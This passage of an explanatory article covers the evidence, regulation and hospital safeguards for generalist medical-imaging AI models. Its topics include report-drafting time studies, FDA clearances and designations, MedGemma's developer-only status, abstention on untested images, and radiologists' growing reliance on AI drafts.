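Savings in daily work may be smaller. HealthDay's *Generative AI Model for Draft Radiological Reporting Improves Documentation Efficiency* describes a prospective study of 23,960 X-rays at an academic health system, half of them read with a drafting model. The average time was 159.8 seconds with the model and 189.2 without it, a saving of 15.5%. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in a day would save about 49 minutes. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* adds that the hospital used the model for all plain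 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, and that the researchers matched the two groups by type of study. They did not assign X-rays at random, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the saving.

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a similar study of 52,230 CT scans of the brain, abdomen, chest and other areas. Radiologists saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report when a generative model drafted it, but they could choose whether to use each draft. If they mostly used drafts for straightforward scans, part of the saving came from those scans being quicker to report anyway. The comparison reports were from just before radiologists began using the model, so any other change in the department could also have affected the result.

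Both systems worked in a real hospital, but each study covered only one modality. Prospective results for models that cover several specialties are much harder to find. The week-long trial of NeuroVFM comes close, but that model reads only head and neck scans. AZoLifeSciences reports that the model's errors came from failing to detect findings in the images, not from misjudging their urgency. A doctor who relied on the written findings would therefore have had no sign that something was missing. The researchers call NeuroVFM a research tool and want it tested at other health systems.

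Faster reporting is only one possible benefit. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026) summarises a review by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beihang University. The researchers recommend comparing clinicians who use a model with clinicians who don't, and measuring repeat examinations and patient outcomes as well as time. A generalist model would need this comparison in each specialty, because saving time on X-rays is little evidence of how the model affects a pathologist's diagnoses.

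### Why device law fits a generalist badly

Authorising a device for a stated intended use worked well for IDx-DR, which had one kind of image, one question and one group of patients. A generalist model has no such limits, especially if users can type any request. A model that accepts nine kinds of image and can do five tasks with each has 45 combinations of image and task, without counting different diseases or patient groups. If each combination needed a trial with 900 participants, like the one for IDx-DR, the manufacturer would have to recruit 40,500 people. Tests on stored images could replace many of those trials, but someone would still have to define the right answer for each task.

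The usual 510(k) route is also awkward for a product that answers any question about any scan because, unlike a nodule detector, such a product has no obvious predecessor on the market.

US law lets the FDA authorise some changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the company will test them. Such a plan suits a nodule detector that the company retrains every year on new X-rays, but it doesn't help much with a model that gains new specialties, because the changed device must keep its original intended use.

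European law starts from the same idea. Before putting the CE mark on a device, a manufacturer has to declare its intended purpose and show that it is safe and performs as claimed for that purpose. In both systems, the easiest approach is to build a broad model and seek authorisation for a small part of what it does.

### One clearance and two designations

DeepHealth did this with Chest XRay, which received 510(k) clearance in September 2026. The company trained a foundation model on a large set of chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the product detects and locates four categories of findings: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities around the heart and main airways, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung.

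Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, notes that the FDA cleared the software for adjunctive use, which means it assists a reader and does not replace one. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model. The software handles only one modality, and the clearance doesn't cover writing reports or answering questions.

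European customers already use a CE-marked product built on the same model, and it analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. This volume is good evidence that hospitals can fit the software into their work, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

Report drafting is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but does not allow it to sell the device. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) says that First Read extends Aidoc's CARE foundation model. It also says that Aidoc's wider platform has analysed more than 120 million patient cases, but that experience is with Aidoc's other tools rather than with First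 Read's drafts.

In late November, Harrison.ai announced that its own drafting software had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation. The software uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history, and a radiologist has to approve every report. According to the announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the device is for investigational use only and the FDA has not cleared it. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four Breakthrough devices, but the announcement puts the clearance rate for all Breakthrough devices at only 16%.

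The company reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study (confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test on 14 kinds of urgent or important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. To judge whether the software helps overall, a hospital would also need to know how many abnormalities the drafts left out that the radiologist had found, how many false findings they added, and whether radiologists believed the correct findings that they had missed themselves.

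### Google's position on MedGemma

Google does not offer MedGemma as a medical product, which avoids the question of intended use. The Google DeepMind page on MedGemma describes the models as a starting point for developers, and Google's documentation calls MedGemma a "developer model" that developers need to validate for their own use. Google does not intend the outputs to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and it asks users to treat all outputs as preliminary.

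MedGemma's licence permits research and commercial development but not direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open-source AI model suite for medical applications*.

Google likewise presents MedGemma 2 as a starting point, not a medical device. Mohta and Golden invite developers to build clinical tools with it for servers or offline devices. This position is reasonable because Google cannot know what others will build, but it leaves most of the safety work to developers. A small clinic that downloads the model may not have the test images or statisticians to do that work, and nobody outside the clinic can easily monitor a copy that runs offline on a phone.

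### Untested images and missing warnings

A generalist model usually produces an answer for an image it has never been tested on, and that answer looks much like any other. Several earlier test results point to this danger. VISTA3D drew nearly empty outlines on PET scans, models described images that nobody had attached, and medical models in RadLE 2.0 tried to answer almost every case.

A model can also report a diseased scan as normal in a well-tested field. InfoQ (2025) reports that the clinician Vikas Gaur gave MedGemma a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model described it as normal. A doctor who received that report would have had no warning of the error. One case does not show how often this happens, and in a specialty without tests, nobody would know how often to expect it.

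Ordinary software that checks images before they reach the model can provide some of the protection. Hospital image files usually include the modality, the body part and the patient's age. A program could compare these with a list of validated uses and reject, for example, a child's wrist X-ray if the hospital has tested the model only on adult chests. This check takes little computation and doesn't depend on the model's output. It will fail if the labels are wrong or missing, as they may be for a photograph from a phone, and it can't detect a rare disease in an otherwise suitable image.

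A model should abstain when it is unsure. The Chinese review recommends uncertainty signals, along with stated indications, prohibited uses and minimum standards for image quality. Developers can test abstention by including images and requests that the model should refuse, as XMedGPT's developers did with requests involving organs that were not in the image. A model that declines every difficult case saves time only on the easy ones, but for a rarely tested specialty, abstaining is probably still better than a confident guess.

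A hospital can find many problems before any patient is at risk by running the model silently, which means that it processes current images but doctors don't see the output. The hospital later compares the output with the final reports and any biopsies or follow-up scans. Local results matter because average results from other sites may not carry over, as MedVersa's uneven ranking across American sites showed.

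### One update changes every task

When several tasks share the same weights, a new version can do better on one task and worse on another, as happened from MedGemma 1 to 1.5. The two sizes of the first MedGemma show a similar trade-off. The table gives their scores out of 100, as reported by Sellergren and colleagues.

| Test | 4 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | 64.9 | 75.3 |
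| Tissue patches | 69.8 | 71.6 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Chest X-rays, five findings (CheXpert) | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| Chest X-rays, three findings (ChestX-ray14) | 50.1 | 45.3 |

A hospital that switched to the larger model for its eye clinic would gain about ten points there but might lose nearly five on one set of chest findings. It would miss that loss if it retested the model only on eye images.

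Fully retesting a new version takes many patients. Suppose the new version reduces the sensitivity for one disease from 90% to 85%, because out of all patients with the disease, it misses 7% that the old version caught and catches 2% that the old one missed. A hospital that ran both versions on the same images would need about 280 patients with the disease for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. For 20 diseases, it would need about 5,600. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

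Hospitals can avoid surprises by keeping a fixed version of a model, but that version won't receive corrections, and the hospital's scanners and patients will still change. Approving each update separately for each task would be more flexible. The eye clinic could move to the new version while the radiology department kept the old one, but the hospital would then have to run two models.

### When doctors trust the draft

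All the drafting products rely on a radiologist to catch the model's errors, so the number that reach the final report depends on how carefully the radiologist checks. At MedGemma's rate in Seoul, 168 of every 1,000 drafts would have serious misses. If radiologists corrected 90% of those drafts, about 17 would remain in the final reports, compared with about 50 if they corrected 70%.

Clear writing may make a report's errors harder to catch. MedVersa's reports in Seoul were clearer than the radiologists' own but had far more serious misses, so a reader who judged a report by its language would have been misled. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the report contains no wrong sentence to correct.

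Readers also seem to change their habits as they get used to a model. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with draft reports from one research model. Over time, they accepted a growing share of the drafts unchanged, which the researchers suggest reflects growing confidence. The same model wrote all the drafts, so the change probably came from the readers rather than from better drafts.

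That confidence could be justified if the radiologists had learned which drafts they could rely on, or dangerous if they had started checking less. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* reports that agreement and quality scores varied significantly for abnormal scans, so the drafts were least dependable on the scans where an error would matter most. The researchers want prospective trials of how growing comfort with AI affects diagnosis.

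A hospital could measure this by planting errors, as the pilot study did, in practice sessions every few months and checking whether its radiologists still catch them. It could also ask radiologists to note their own findings before opening the draft. This would make them less likely to adopt the model's mistakes, but it would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

The Chinese review recommends that hospitals log inputs, outputs, clinicians' edits and software versions. Hospitals then need to analyse those logs by specialty. Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 adult chest X-rays and 100 scans of children in a month, and radiologists make major edits to 10% of the drafts in each group. If the rate for children doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 10.0% to 10.1%, which is too small a change to notice. Edits also show only the errors that someone caught, so the hospital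 needs to compare a sample of reports with later evidence, as the Seoul team did with CT.

### Approval in stages

The Chinese review recommends starting with limited tasks that a person can check, such as sorting scans by urgency, drafting reports or outlining a structure that a doctor then corrects. A hospital could begin with adult chest X-rays, where the most evidence exists, and add another modality or patient group only after the model passes local tests for it. Regulators could authorise uses in the same order. DeepHealth says its foundation model should make it faster to develop tools for further findings. Under this approach, each new finding would need its own evidence before radiologists could use a tool for it.

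Staged approval would be slower than approving the single broad system that supporters of generalist models had in mind. It would also favour common conditions. Specialties with little data would probably wait longest, and their doctors may be tempted to use the model before it is approved for their work if it is already installed for something else.
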